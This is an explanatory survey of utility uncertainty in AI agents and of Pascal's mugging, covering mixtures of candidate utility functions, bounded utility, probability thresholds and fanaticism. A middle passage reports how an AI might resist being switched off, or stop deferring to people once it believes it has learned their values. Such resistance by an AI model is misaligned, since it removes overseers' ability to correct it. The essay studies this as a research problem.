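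The agent could also make an object that works as both a paperclip and a staple, called a "stapleclip" in the discussion. If a stapleclip takes 1.5 times as much material as a paperclip, the agent can make two thirds as many objects, and each counts under both utility functions. Its expected utility is then two thirds of the maximum possible number of paperclips, compared with half if it makes only paperclips. If a stapleclip takes more than twice as much material, the agent prefers to make only paperclips or only staples, at the risk of choosing the wrong function.

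Armstrong does not think such gambling is always a mistake. *When Goodharting is optimal* describes a robot that earns reward for each turn spent on the left square under one candidate, and for each turn spent on the right square under the other. Going back and forth wastes turns in the middle. If each candidate were equally likely to turn out the more probable one, supporters of both would agree in advance that the robot should stay on the favoured side. He argues that people fear this behaviour in real cases because they know something about their values that the example leaves out:

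- A complicated true function may get a low weight, because learning methods tend to favour simple candidates.
- It may be harder to satisfy than its rivals, so the agent puts its effort elsewhere.
- Its returns may diminish, so that twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as some of each.

The scale of each candidate utility function matters too. Multiplying one candidate's utilities by 100 increases its influence as much as multiplying its weight by 100. Armstrong proposes putting all the candidates on a common scale first, although he accepts that every method of doing so introduces some distortion.

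### Steep losses

Armstrong replies that the outvoting argument assumes true utility is roughly proportional to resources. If true utility falls steeply when any key variable is lost, the agent will not sacrifice that variable for modest gains elsewhere. *very different very adequate outcomes* gives a reason to think human utility behaves this way, since people seem to weigh the loss of something they value much more heavily than a gain. It suggests that a softened minimum over many preferences describes human values better than any single preference does.

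Suppose that each utility in the paperclip example is now the square root of the share of resources that goes to it. With weights of 50% each, the agent divides its resources equally, and each function reaches 71% of its maximum. With 90% on paperclips and 10% on staples, staples get only 1.2% of the resources, but that is enough for 11% of the maximum. So an unlikely candidate now gets some resources, though they may still be too few to prevent a disaster.

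Demski agreed that some extra assumption is necessary but was unsure whether it should be about resources. He thought it more promising to consider where the candidates come from. They all try to generalise from the same evidence about people, so they should overlap a great deal, and it should be hard for a plan to score well on most of them while completely failing one. He did not think this was quite enough, because the candidates give similar scores to familiar plans and differ most on unfamiliar ones. Unless some familiar plan already satisfies them all fully, the plan with the highest average score is likely to be an unfamiliar one, and some candidates may score it very low.

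A reader replied that a sensible agent would notice the disagreement and ask people before it acted. This is a good answer while the agent can still gain information about what people want, but *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* points out that uncertainty about utility makes no difference after that. Demski added that an agent won't use unlimited resources to learn ever finer details of what people want. At some point it will stop asking and maximise the average it has.

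He also mentioned a way to combine candidates that would never sacrifice one completely. The agent could raise each utility to the power of its weight and multiply the results, so that a zero for any candidate makes the product zero. With linear returns and weights of 90% and 10%, the agent would give paperclips 90% of its resources and staples 10%. Demski expected this rule to have other problems. If two candidates on a long list can never both be above zero, for example, every option scores zero and the agent can't use the rule to choose between them.

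### An agent that looks for its goal in the world

In the online discussion where the claim first appeared, one participant proposed another version of this reply, in which the agent has a rule that takes the present state of the world and returns a utility function, for example by working out what people value now. The agent doesn't know the present state exactly, so it considers the states the world might be in, applies the rule to each, and makes the decision with the highest expected utility across them.

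The person who had made the original claim thought that such an agent is not literally an expected utility maximiser, because it cannot do the calculation inside its own head, but asked whether it might still be maximising something else. It is. If F is the rule, s the present state and o the outcome, the agent maximises the expected value of

G(s, o) = the utility that F(s) gives to o

and G never changes. The utility functions that F might return are the candidates, and the weight of each is the probability that the world is in a state for which F returns it. The proposal is therefore a way of choosing candidates and weights. The rule is itself a proxy if it would return the wrong function even to an agent that knew everything about the world.

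*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates a bad rule with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but is not quite sure which colour that is. The AI has good reason to study people closely, but nothing it learns about colour will make it give up the paperclips. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* separates two tasks. Learning what people value is fairly easy for a capable AI, and even a hostile one would do it for its own purposes. The hard part is building in a procedure that picks out those values as the thing to maximise.

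The indirect approach still has advantages over writing the goal down. A rule for finding people's values may be far shorter than a full description of them. The rule refers to people's present values, so the agent gains nothing by changing what they will want later. The theorem of Marklund and colleagues, which implies that a safe proxy may need an enormous amount of information, does not apply directly. It assumes that, once the true reward is given, the proxy contains no further information about the environment, but this agent gets its goal from the environment. Much of the information could therefore come from the environment rather than the designers.

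The participant also thought the agent might repair minor errors in its rule, because people would want it to. The agent judges any change by the utility function its present rule returns, so it may approve such a repair if the rule is already nearly correct, but it will not if the rule is about paperclips.

The Off-Switch Game, a model of cooperation between people and AI, suggests that an AI will let people switch it off if it is uncertain about their preferences. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) argues that it might not, because the AI may not value learning and, even if it does, may not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. Another problem, called fully updated deference, is that an AI that expects to learn everything useful by watching people has no further reason to obey them. Defenders of this approach answer that if the true utility function is among the candidates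 the AI considers and the AI's beliefs are accurate, people would lose by switching it off. This is correct, but the off switch is most valuable when one of those conditions fails.

### How much weight the true goal needs

It is possible to say fairly exactly when a mixture protects the true goal. Scale every candidate so that the worst attainable outcome is 0 and the best is 1, and let w be the weight of the true function. Suppose some available option is a good compromise, worth at least 1 − d to every candidate. Its average is then at least 1 − d, and the average of the option the agent chooses is at least as high. The other candidates can contribute no more than 1 − w to that average, so the true function must contribute at least w − d. Dividing by w gives

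true utility of the chosen option ≥ 1 − d/w

If the compromise lowers no candidate's utility by more than d = 2% and the true function has a weight of w = 10%, true utility is at least 0.8. A weight well below one half can therefore be enough, as Armstrong argued, provided that d is much smaller than w. If w is also 2%, the guarantee disappears.

Both quantities are hard to control. A learning method that halves a candidate's initial weight for each extra bit in its description gives the true function about a millionth of the weight of a rival that is 20 bits shorter. Evidence about people can make up for this, but only if it favours the true function over the rival. The candidates that remain may be those that no available evidence can tell apart.

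How much a compromise gives up depends on what the agent can do. When little more is attainable, a modest improvement on the present world might score reasonably well on every candidate utility function. For an agent that can rearrange everything, the same improvement could score 0.01 on a scale whose top is a universe full of paperclips. The compromise remains good only if the candidates, including the wrong ones, reach most of their value with modest resources. Designers can choose candidates with this property, but if the true goal lacks it, they have given up part of that goal to make the agent safer.

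The reply may well succeed for a narrow task, where designers can probably list what matters and allow for steep losses. But nobody knows how to check that the list is complete for an agent with great power over the world, and agreement among the candidates is no evidence that it is. So the reply does not yet give designers a way to build a powerful maximiser they could know to be safe.

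## Pascal's mugging when the probabilities are right

All these agents go wrong because of some mistake in their utilities. But in Pascal's mugging, an agent seems to choose badly even if its utility function is the true one and its probabilities are exactly those the evidence supports. The fault would then have to lie in the rule of maximising expected utility.

### The mugger's offer

Yudkowsky (2007) named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging*, after discussing a variant with Peter de Blanc and two others in the summer of 2006. In his version, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our world, which he says is a simulation, to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion threes. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

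In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its value the next day. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man is honest, so the mugger raises the promise to 2,000 times its value. Pascal still refuses, because he doubts that the man has 20,000 livres. The mugger then claims that he can produce any finite amount of happiness by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the man can do this and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶).

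The ten livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal. He counts every happy day equally, however many he already has and however far off they are. The mugger promises him 10¹⁸ extra happy days, so the expected gain from paying is

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days

and Pascal hands over the wallet.

The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any earthly cost. A common objection is that other possible gods might reward atheists, and that one infinite reward cancels another. The mugger's reward is finite, so an equally large possible loss would cancel it only if the two were exactly equally likely. Suppose there is also a 0.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ chance that the mugger takes 10¹⁸ happy days away from anyone who pays. The difference between the two chances is only 10⁻¹⁷, but that still makes paying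 worth ten happy days in expectation, which is more than the one day the wallet is worth.

Pascal's mugging doesn't require magic either. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub wants a pint. His argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect what happens to humanity.

### Rewards that outgrow their probabilities

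Pascal is vulnerable because his utility has no upper limit and the mugger can raise the reward faster than the probability of getting it falls. A simple lottery has both features. Somebody tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and if this takes n tosses, the player wins 3ⁿ happy days.

| Tosses (n) | Probability (2⁻ⁿ) | Happy days (3ⁿ) | Probability × days | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
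| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 59,049 | 57.7 | 170 |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 3.5 billion | 3,325 | 9,973 |
| 30 | 0.00000000093 | 206 trillion | 191,751 | 575,250 |

The total grows without limit, so the expected utility is infinite and a maximiser would give up any finite number of happy days to play. Yet seven players in eight win 27 days or fewer. If the prize were 1.5ⁿ instead, the products would shrink and add up to 3. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed the original version of this puzzle, the St Petersburg game, in 1713. In that version, the prize doubles with each toss and every product is 1.

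Infinite sums also stop the rule from comparing options. Adding one happy day to every prize makes the lottery better however the coin falls, but both lotteries have infinite expected utility. If the losses grow as fast as the gains, there may be no sum, because the total depends on the order of the terms.

Whether the right probabilities always shrink fast enough to prevent this depends on which hypotheses deserve a probability above zero. Solomonoff induction, a well-known formal version of Occam's razor, roughly halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it, regardless of how long the program runs or how much memory it needs. As Yudkowsky pointed out, a very short program can define 3↑↑↑↑3, so a hypothesis about that many people need not be much less probable than one about a thousand.

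De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, turned this observation into a theorem. The agent in it faces an unknown function that turns each whole number it puts in into another whole number, and it has tried a finite number of inputs. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits what it has seen.
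- In a numbered list of all programs, those probabilities never drop below some positive function of the program's number that a computer could calculate.
- Utility depends on the output, and its size is always at least that of some computable function with no upper limit.

It follows that the expected utility of every untried input is undefined. The proof has four steps.

1. Let B(j) be the largest output that any of the first j programs gives for the untried input. B outgrows every computable function, in the sense that it exceeds each of them infinitely often.
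2. Take the program that gives B(j). Use it to construct a hypothesis that fits all the data so far and predicts, for the untried input, an output whose utility is at least B(j) in size.
3. The probability of this hypothesis has a computable lower limit, so 1/probability has a computable upper limit, which B exceeds infinitely often. In those cases the utility is at least 1/probability in size.
4. Infinitely many terms of the sum therefore have a size of 1 or more, so the sum never settles.

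A computable utility function thus has well-defined expected utilities under these probabilities if and only if it is bounded. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends this result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly and whose utility depends on what it perceives. If the agent's utility is unbounded above and below, in a way that a computer can detect, no policy has a well-defined expected utility.

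The second paper also lists ways around the theorem. An uncomputable utility function can be unbounded and still have finite expectations, and the theorem doesn't cover a utility function that depends on more than perceptions. The agent could also give some computable hypotheses no probability at all. But Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, objects to a similar proposal about the St Petersburg game because a probability should respond to evidence, and the wish to avoid a paradox is not evidence. This way out would not help Pascal in any case, since he loses his wallet even though his sum has only a few terms and causes no mathematical trouble.

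### A ceiling on utility

De Blanc's simplest way out is to make utility bounded. Suppose that nothing can be worth more than 10⁶ on a scale where one happy day is worth 1. A 10⁻¹⁶ chance of even the best possible outcome is then worth at most

10⁻¹⁶ × 10⁶ = 10⁻¹⁰

and Pascal keeps his wallet, whatever the mugger promises. The ceiling has to be fairly low, since with a ceiling of 10²⁰ the original offer could still be worth nearly 100.

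There is also a reason to accept a ceiling on utility that doesn't depend on muggings. Kosonen explains that continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, requires a ceiling once lotteries can have infinitely many outcomes. Without a ceiling, a lottery could have infinite expected utility, like the one with prizes of 3ⁿ. Continuity requires some mixture of this lottery and a bad prize to be exactly as good as a sure prize in between. No such mixture exists, because any chance of playing the lottery, however small, also has infinite expected utility.

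The drawback of bounding utility is that extra good things hardly matter once there are very many. Suppose N happy days have a utility of 10⁶ × N/(N + 10⁶), so that the first day is worth about 1 and no number of days is worth a million. A billion happy days for certain is then worth about 999,001. A 99.9% chance of any larger number is worth less than 999,000, so the agent chooses the certain billion even if the larger number is 3↑↑↑↑3.

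Kosonen finds such results hard to accept in ethics, where it seems odd that an extra happy life should matter less because many people are already happy. Her main objection is that bounded utility can favour an option that is worse for somebody and better for nobody. She assumes that total well-being determines how good a world is. To see how the objection works, suppose a total of W has a utility of 100 × W/(W + 10), which cannot exceed 100, and that the same function describes how good gambles are for one person, Alice. A coin toss will settle what happens:

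- The safe option gives Alice a well-being of 10 whichever way the coin lands.
- The risky option gives her 40 on heads and 5 on tails.
- Whatever she chooses, other people will have a total well-being of 990 on heads and 0 on tails.

| Option | Total on heads | Total on tails | Expected utility for Alice | Expected utility overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1,000 | 10 | 50.0 | 74.5 |
| Risky | 1,030 | 5 | 56.7 | 66.2 |

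The risky option is better for Alice and makes no difference to anyone else, but it ranks worse overall. On heads the world is already close to the ceiling, so Alice's gain of 30 hardly counts, while her loss on tails counts in full. Kosonen shows that having both a ceiling and a floor always produces such a case, whatever Alice's attitude to risk.

The objection applies to more than the view that total well-being settles how good a world is. Kosonen notes that it applies in exactly the same way if a life adds value only when its well-being is above some critical level. It also applies to the view that average well-being matters, and to many others, if there is no limit to how high one person's utility can be. A further question is whether the true utility function has a ceiling. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, distinguishes the value of an outcome, such as the number of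 happy lives in it, from its utility, which may rise ever more slowly as value increases. If the true utility function has a ceiling, Pascal had the wrong utility function, and a bounded one corrects his mistake. If it does not, an agent that adopts a ceiling to protect itself from muggers is maximising a proxy.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli responded to his own St Petersburg game by treating very small probabilities as zero. Kosonen collects thresholds that others have since proposed. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people usually ignore that chance. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. The philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁶.

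Monton's threshold narrowly lets Pascal ignore the mugger. Pascal thought there was a 10⁻¹⁵ chance that the man had magic powers, and a 10⁻¹⁶ chance that he had them and would use them as promised. If Pascal had trusted a magician to keep his word, the second probability would have been above the threshold and he would have paid. Any threshold still allows fanatical choices when the probabilities are just above it. A much higher threshold would rule out more of these choices, but it would also have people ignore risks they ought to take seriously.

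Small risks also add up. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and ten million people each consider doing something that has a 10⁻⁷ chance of causing a disaster. Each of them may ignore the risk. If the risks are independent and everyone goes ahead, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^10,000,000 ≈ 63%

Kosonen gives an example in which a single act is enough. Someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everybody enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and the bullet is so unlikely to hit any particular person that, under a threshold rule, each may ignore the danger. The shot is then good for everyone, although it will probably injure somebody. So thresholds, like ceilings, conflict with the principle that what is better for each person is better overall.

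An agent could instead ask whether the whole group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. But then its decision depends on how many other people face the same choice, even distant people it cannot affect. In another of Kosonen's examples, this approach implies that a defence station with a tiny chance of stopping an asteroid should try if it is one of many such stations, but not if it is the only one.

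A threshold can also lead an agent to pay for something it could have had for free. Kosonen shows this for a closely related rule with an example of two lottery tickets, which also works for thresholds. Ticket A pays an enormous prize for seven correct numbers, which has a chance of 10⁻⁷. Ticket B pays a modest prize for at least five, which has a chance of 10⁻⁴. With a threshold of one in a million, the agent treats A as worthless but gives B some value. It holds B and knows that if it gets five numbers right, somebody will offer to exchange B for A. The chance of seven would then be 1 in 1,000, so the agent would accept. But the agent considers A worthless now, so it pays a fee to prevent the offer, even though it could keep B for free by declining.

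### Probabilities that shrink with the stakes

When the mugger raised his promise to 20,000 livres, Pascal lowered his probability that the mugger would keep it. If the right probability always fell at least as fast as the reward rose, the mugger could never promise enough to persuade him.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason why it might, in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. As Kosonen summarises it, a large number of people cannot all have complete control over one another's existence. If N people exist and only one of them decides the fate of the rest, the chance of being that person is about 1/N. Let p be the probability of the mugger's story before this adjustment. The expected number of lives that depend on paying is then

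p × (1/N) × N = p

If p is 10⁻¹⁶, the expected gain is far too small to justify handing over the wallet, however large N is. The penalty is a claim about what the evidence supports, so it changes neither the rule nor the utility function. It also violates an assumption of de Blanc's theorem, because probabilities that shrink in proportion to the stakes don't have the kind of computable lower bound that the theorem requires.

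But the penalty does not obviously apply to Bostrom's story, in which the mugger promises the happy days to Pascal himself. Kosonen points out that it is much less surprising for someone to have great influence over his own future than over the lives of countless strangers.

*Pascal's Muggle* (2013), a later post by Yudkowsky, discusses a problem the penalty creates with evidence. Suppose the mugger says that 10¹⁰⁰ lives are at stake, and the penalty puts the odds that he is telling the truth at 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. To raise those odds to even, Pascal would need evidence that is 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely if the mugger is telling the truth as if he is lying. If the mugger then tears a hole in the sky, Pascal may be hallucinating. Even if the chance of such a hallucination is only one in a trillion, the sight can raise the odds by a factor of at most 10¹², to 1 in 10⁸⁸. So a mugger who had these powers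 could do almost nothing to prove it. Defenders of the penalty can reply that such muggers are so rare that it is right to disbelieve every one of them. That reply is consistent, but it requires Pascal to dismiss in advance nearly any evidence he could see for such claims.

In his first post, Yudkowsky had considered a cruder penalty that would lower the probability of any hypothesis that takes a lot of computation to simulate. He objected that this might commit people to believing that galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop. Hanson's version avoids this because it penalises a person's influence over a large universe rather than the universe's size.

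### Accepting the offer

The remaining response is that Pascal is right to pay. Wilkinson defends the more general view, fanaticism, that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good. In his example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one life for certain by buying bed nets or fund speculative research with a minute chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. Wilkinson admits that he intuitively favours the bed nets.

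Wilkinson does not trust that intuition, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These results justify caution, but they are weaker evidence against Pascal's critics than he suggests. Neglecting a 1% risk is clearly a mistake, but a chance of 10⁻¹⁶ is 100 trillion times smaller, so neglecting it may not be.

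Another objection, from Monton, is that people live only once, and nobody lives long enough to make the number of attempts over which long shots pay off on average. Wilkinson grants that this has some force when only the agent's own life is at stake. But he replies that in moral decisions the outcome depends on the choices of a great many people, and fanatical choices will eventually pay off if enough of them are made. Even if ten billion people each took a million gambles like Pascal's, though, they could expect to win only about once.

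Wilkinson's argument for fanaticism rests on what people must accept if they reject it. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas illustrate the dilemma with a story that Kosonen retells. Someone has one year left to live. The devil offers him ten years instead, with a probability of 0.999, then 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by a tenth of a per cent, so each seems well worth taking. After 50,000 trades, he has a chance of about 2 in 10²² of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and he dies soon afterwards.

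To avoid this he has to refuse one of the trades, or deny that if each deal is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first. An agent with a threshold of one in a million refuses the 13,809th trade, which takes the probability just below the threshold, however many years it offers. With the bounded utility function 10⁶ × N/(N + 10⁶), he refuses the eighth trade, because his 10 million years are already worth more than 99.9% of the maximum. Both refusals look arbitrary, though many people will find them easier to accept than the final gamble. Wilkinson concedes that the argument may not persuade these people.

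Kosonen takes a stronger argument from the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell and others. It uses two principles, stochastic dominance and separability, and does not depend on a long chain of trades. Under stochastic dominance, one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Under separability, events on a distant planet that nobody here can affect make no difference to which option is better.

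Compare one happy life for certain with a 0.4 chance of four happy lives. Suppose the same random draw also decides how many happy lives there will be on a distant planet:

| Probability | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy lives on the distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total with the safe option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total with the risky option | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The safe option gives a 0.4 chance of a total of one and a 0.2 chance of a total of four. The risky option gives a 0.2 chance of one and a 0.4 chance of four, and the chances of two and three are the same for both options. The risky option is therefore better by dominance when we count both planets, so by separability it must also be better when we count only this one. The same construction works for any probability p and any prize of more than 1/p lives. For a chance of 10⁻¹⁶, a prize of just over 10¹⁶ lives is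 enough. Wilkinson similarly argues that people who reject fanaticism must let events in ancient Egypt affect which option is better now.

Fanatics have trouble with these principles too. Russell also showed that dominance and separability contradict each other once lotteries can have infinitely many outcomes. Suppose one game awards 2ⁿ happy lives, where n is the number of tosses a dime takes to land heads, and a second game awards one life fewer in every case. By dominance, the first game is better. By separability, playing it on two planets is better than playing the second game on both. But a penny toss can link the two copies of the second game by deciding which planet gets a single life and which gets 2 × 2ⁿ − 1. Each planet still faces the odds of the second game, yet the total is always 2 × 2ⁿ, the same as when both planets share one result of the first game. So the pair that should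 be worse is exactly as good. Kosonen concludes that the argument for fanaticism fails unless separability has some special justification for lotteries with finitely many outcomes.

A fanatic can also lose money in a similar way to an agent with a threshold. Suppose she owns a ticket for a St Petersburg game. Every prize is finite, but a new game has infinite expected utility. Once she knows her prize, she will therefore pay $100 to exchange it for a new game. If the new game has slightly smaller prizes than her ticket, she can see beforehand that the exchange would be a bad deal. She therefore pays $50 now to make sure that nobody offers it to her, although she could have refused the offer.

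None of this shows that Pascal has miscalculated. If 10¹⁶ people in his position accepted independent offers like his, about one of them would receive 10¹⁸ happy days and the others would lose a day each. Their combined net gain would be 99 times what they gave up. Pascal's figures describe this correctly, and they also imply that he will almost certainly get nothing. Anyone who accepts his figures and still thinks he should have kept his wallet must therefore reject the rule he followed.

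## Pascal's mugging when the probabilities are estimates

Bostrom's story stipulates that Pascal's figure of 1 in 10 quadrillion is correct. A real person would have to estimate such a probability on the spot, and this proxy probability could easily differ from the evidential probability by a factor of a thousand. If Pascal knows that he makes such errors, he can allow for them, and one might hope that doing so would lead him to keep his wallet.

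### Errors too small to notice

An error in a probability matters more when the stakes are higher. Suppose Pascal's estimate is too high by 10⁻¹⁶. In a decision about the rest of his life, say 30,000 days, the error shifts his expected utility by 3 × 10⁻¹² days, or about a quarter of a microsecond. When a mugger offers 10¹⁸ days, the same error shifts it by 100 days and determines whether Pascal pays.

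Forecasters can't correct such an error from experience. A forecaster who often gives a 10% chance of rain can count how often it rains on those days, but checking a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ this way would take about 10¹⁶ similar cases.

People also tend to be overconfident. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes experiments by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein in which people who said they were 100% sure of an answer were right only 70% to 85% of the time. According to *Probability and Predictions* (Alexander, 2017), people who put their chance of being wrong at one in a million are wrong about 5% of the time. These results come from quiz questions and may not apply to Pascal's mugging, but they give no reason to trust anyone's probability estimate of 10⁻¹⁶.

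Careful calculation has a similar weakness. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the argument is flawed. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical papers which suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of their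 papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones.

Allowing for flaws in this way nearly always raises a tiny probability, because it has hardly any room to fall. This gives Pascal more reason to pay the mugger. Suppose he thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that his reasoning about magicians is flawed, and that if it is, the mugger has a one in a billion chance of being honest. His probability that the mugger is honest then rises from 10⁻¹⁶ to about 10⁻¹², and the expected value of the offer rises from 100 happy days to a million.

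### A mugger who asks first

The order of the dialogue also matters. In the exchange that *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* quotes, the mugger first asks how likely Pascal thinks it is that he will deliver on any promise, "however extravagantly generous it may seem". The mugger works out what to offer only after Pascal has answered.

This lets the mugger choose the reward to fit the estimate. It also gives him one estimate for promises of every size, so Pascal has agreed not to become more suspicious as the promise grows. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, argues that Pascal should become more suspicious, and notes that the mugger did not object when Pascal reasoned this way earlier in the story.

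Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues the dialogue. Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that a gang of muggers preys on expected utility maximisers with unbounded utility functions. A gang member asks for the probability p that he is honest and then promises

u = k/p happy days

with k greater than 1, the value of the wallet. The offer then seems to be worth p × u = k, so Pascal accepts it whatever p was. With k at 1.5, an estimate of 10⁻¹² leads to a promise of 1.5 trillion days and an estimate of 10⁻²⁰ to one of 1.5 × 10²⁰. The larger promise costs the mugger no more to make.

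Arnauld suggests that Pascal decide now how to respond tomorrow, allowing for the mistakes he is likely to make when he meets the next mugger. Pascal agrees to choose the plan with the highest expected utility according to his present probabilities, and to stick to it.

### When the estimate carries no information

In Russell's first model, half of the muggers have a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ of being honest, given how they look, and the other half have a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Pascal can't tell them apart and is equally likely to guess "high" or "low" whichever kind he meets. His guess is therefore no evidence about the mugger, and the probability that he should plan with is the average:

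½ × 10⁻¹⁶ + ½ × 10⁻²⁰ = 5.0005 × 10⁻¹⁷

(Russell's draft has 5.005, a slip that does not affect the argument.) Suppose the mugger's offer will seem to be worth 1.5.

| Pascal's estimate | Promised days | Seems worth | Worth by his present probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 | 7,500 |

The wallet is worth 1, so Pascal should plan to refuse the mugger who looks more honest and pay the one who looks less honest. Pascal calls this bizarre, but it follows because both muggers are equally likely to keep their word and the gang has the one who looks less honest promise 10,000 times as much.

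Pascal objects that if his impressions are worthless, he should ignore them and keep to the average. That is the better way to form beliefs, but he will still hand over his wallet every time, because a gang member who hears "5.0005 × 10⁻¹⁷" will promise about 3 × 10¹⁶ days, and the offer really will be worth 1.5. Arnauld replies that real impressions carry some information, so Pascal has to adjust his probability and may adjust it by the wrong amount.

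Whether an agent adjusts its probabilities too much or too little can make a great difference. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024), in *The Perils of Overreaction*, study a malicious bettor who knows how an agent reacts to evidence but not what evidence it has seen. Suppose an agent gives a claim a probability of 0.5, then sees evidence that should move it to 0.6 or 0.4, with equal chances. If the agent jumps to 0.8 or 0.2 instead, the bettor can offer a bet that wins 3 if the claim is true and loses 7 if it is false. At 0.8 the bet seems worth 1, but at the correct 0.6 it is worth −1. The bettor can make the expected loss as large as he likes by multiplying the stakes.

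Von Beringe and Whitmeyer prove that an agent that always underreacts is safe from this bettor. If its probability moves only to 0.55 or 0.45, any bet it wrongly accepts after one piece of evidence is good enough after the other to make up for the loss.

In Russell's first model Pascal overreacts, because he changes his estimate when the evidence supports no change. A mugger who promised everyone a fixed 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days could exploit this. Pascal would pay only when his estimate was high, and would give up something worth 1 for an offer worth 0.75. But underreacting would not protect him from the gang, since its members learn his estimate before they make the offer. Suppose a shifty look should lower his estimate to 10⁻²⁰, but he lowers it only to 10⁻¹⁸. The mugger will promise 1.5 × 10¹⁸ days, and the offer will be worth 0.015.

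### Errors measured in powers of ten

Russell's second model lets Pascal's impressions carry some information. It expresses probabilities as log odds, log₁₀(p/(1 − p)). For a tiny probability, this is almost exactly the exponent when the probability is written as a power of ten, so 10⁻¹⁶ has log odds of about −16. Before he meets a mugger, Pascal thinks that the log odds the evidence will support are normally distributed with mean −16 and standard deviation 2. His estimate, E, is those log odds plus a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, so the estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

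Russell points out that such estimates are biased as probabilities even though they are unbiased in log odds. The average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, well above the middle value. This seems a principled reason to scale tiny estimates down.

How far to scale them takes three steps to work out.

1. Once Pascal has his estimate, the right log odds are again normally distributed. The mean is a weighted average of the estimate and −16, with weights in proportion to 1/3² and 1/2², which gives (4/13) × E + (9/13) × (−16).
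2. The variance is 1/(1/2² + 1/3²) = 36/13, or about 2.77.
3. The value of an offer depends on the average probability, not on the average log odds. The average of 10 to the power of a normal variable is 10 to the power of its mean plus 1.151 times its variance, where 1.151 is half the natural logarithm of 10.

Together these give

log₁₀(corrected probability) = (4/13) × E − 7.89

The last two columns of the table show what this implies for an offer from the gang that seems to be worth 1.5, and for a fixed promise of 10¹² days.

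| Estimate | Corrected probability | Change | Gang's offer | Fixed promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 224 times lower | 0.007 | 45 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9 times lower | 0.16 | 11 |
| 10⁻¹² | 2.6 × 10⁻¹² | 2.6 times higher | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 1,500 times higher | 2,300 | 0.15 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 900,000 times higher | 1.4 million | 0.009 |

Russell's draft gives different results. There, an estimate of 10⁻¹² falls by a factor of 225, one of 10⁻¹⁰ falls by a factor of about 5,000, and one of 10⁻²⁰ rises by a factor of about 1,500. Using 13/36 instead of 36/13 in the third step produces these figures, so the draft probably contains a slip.

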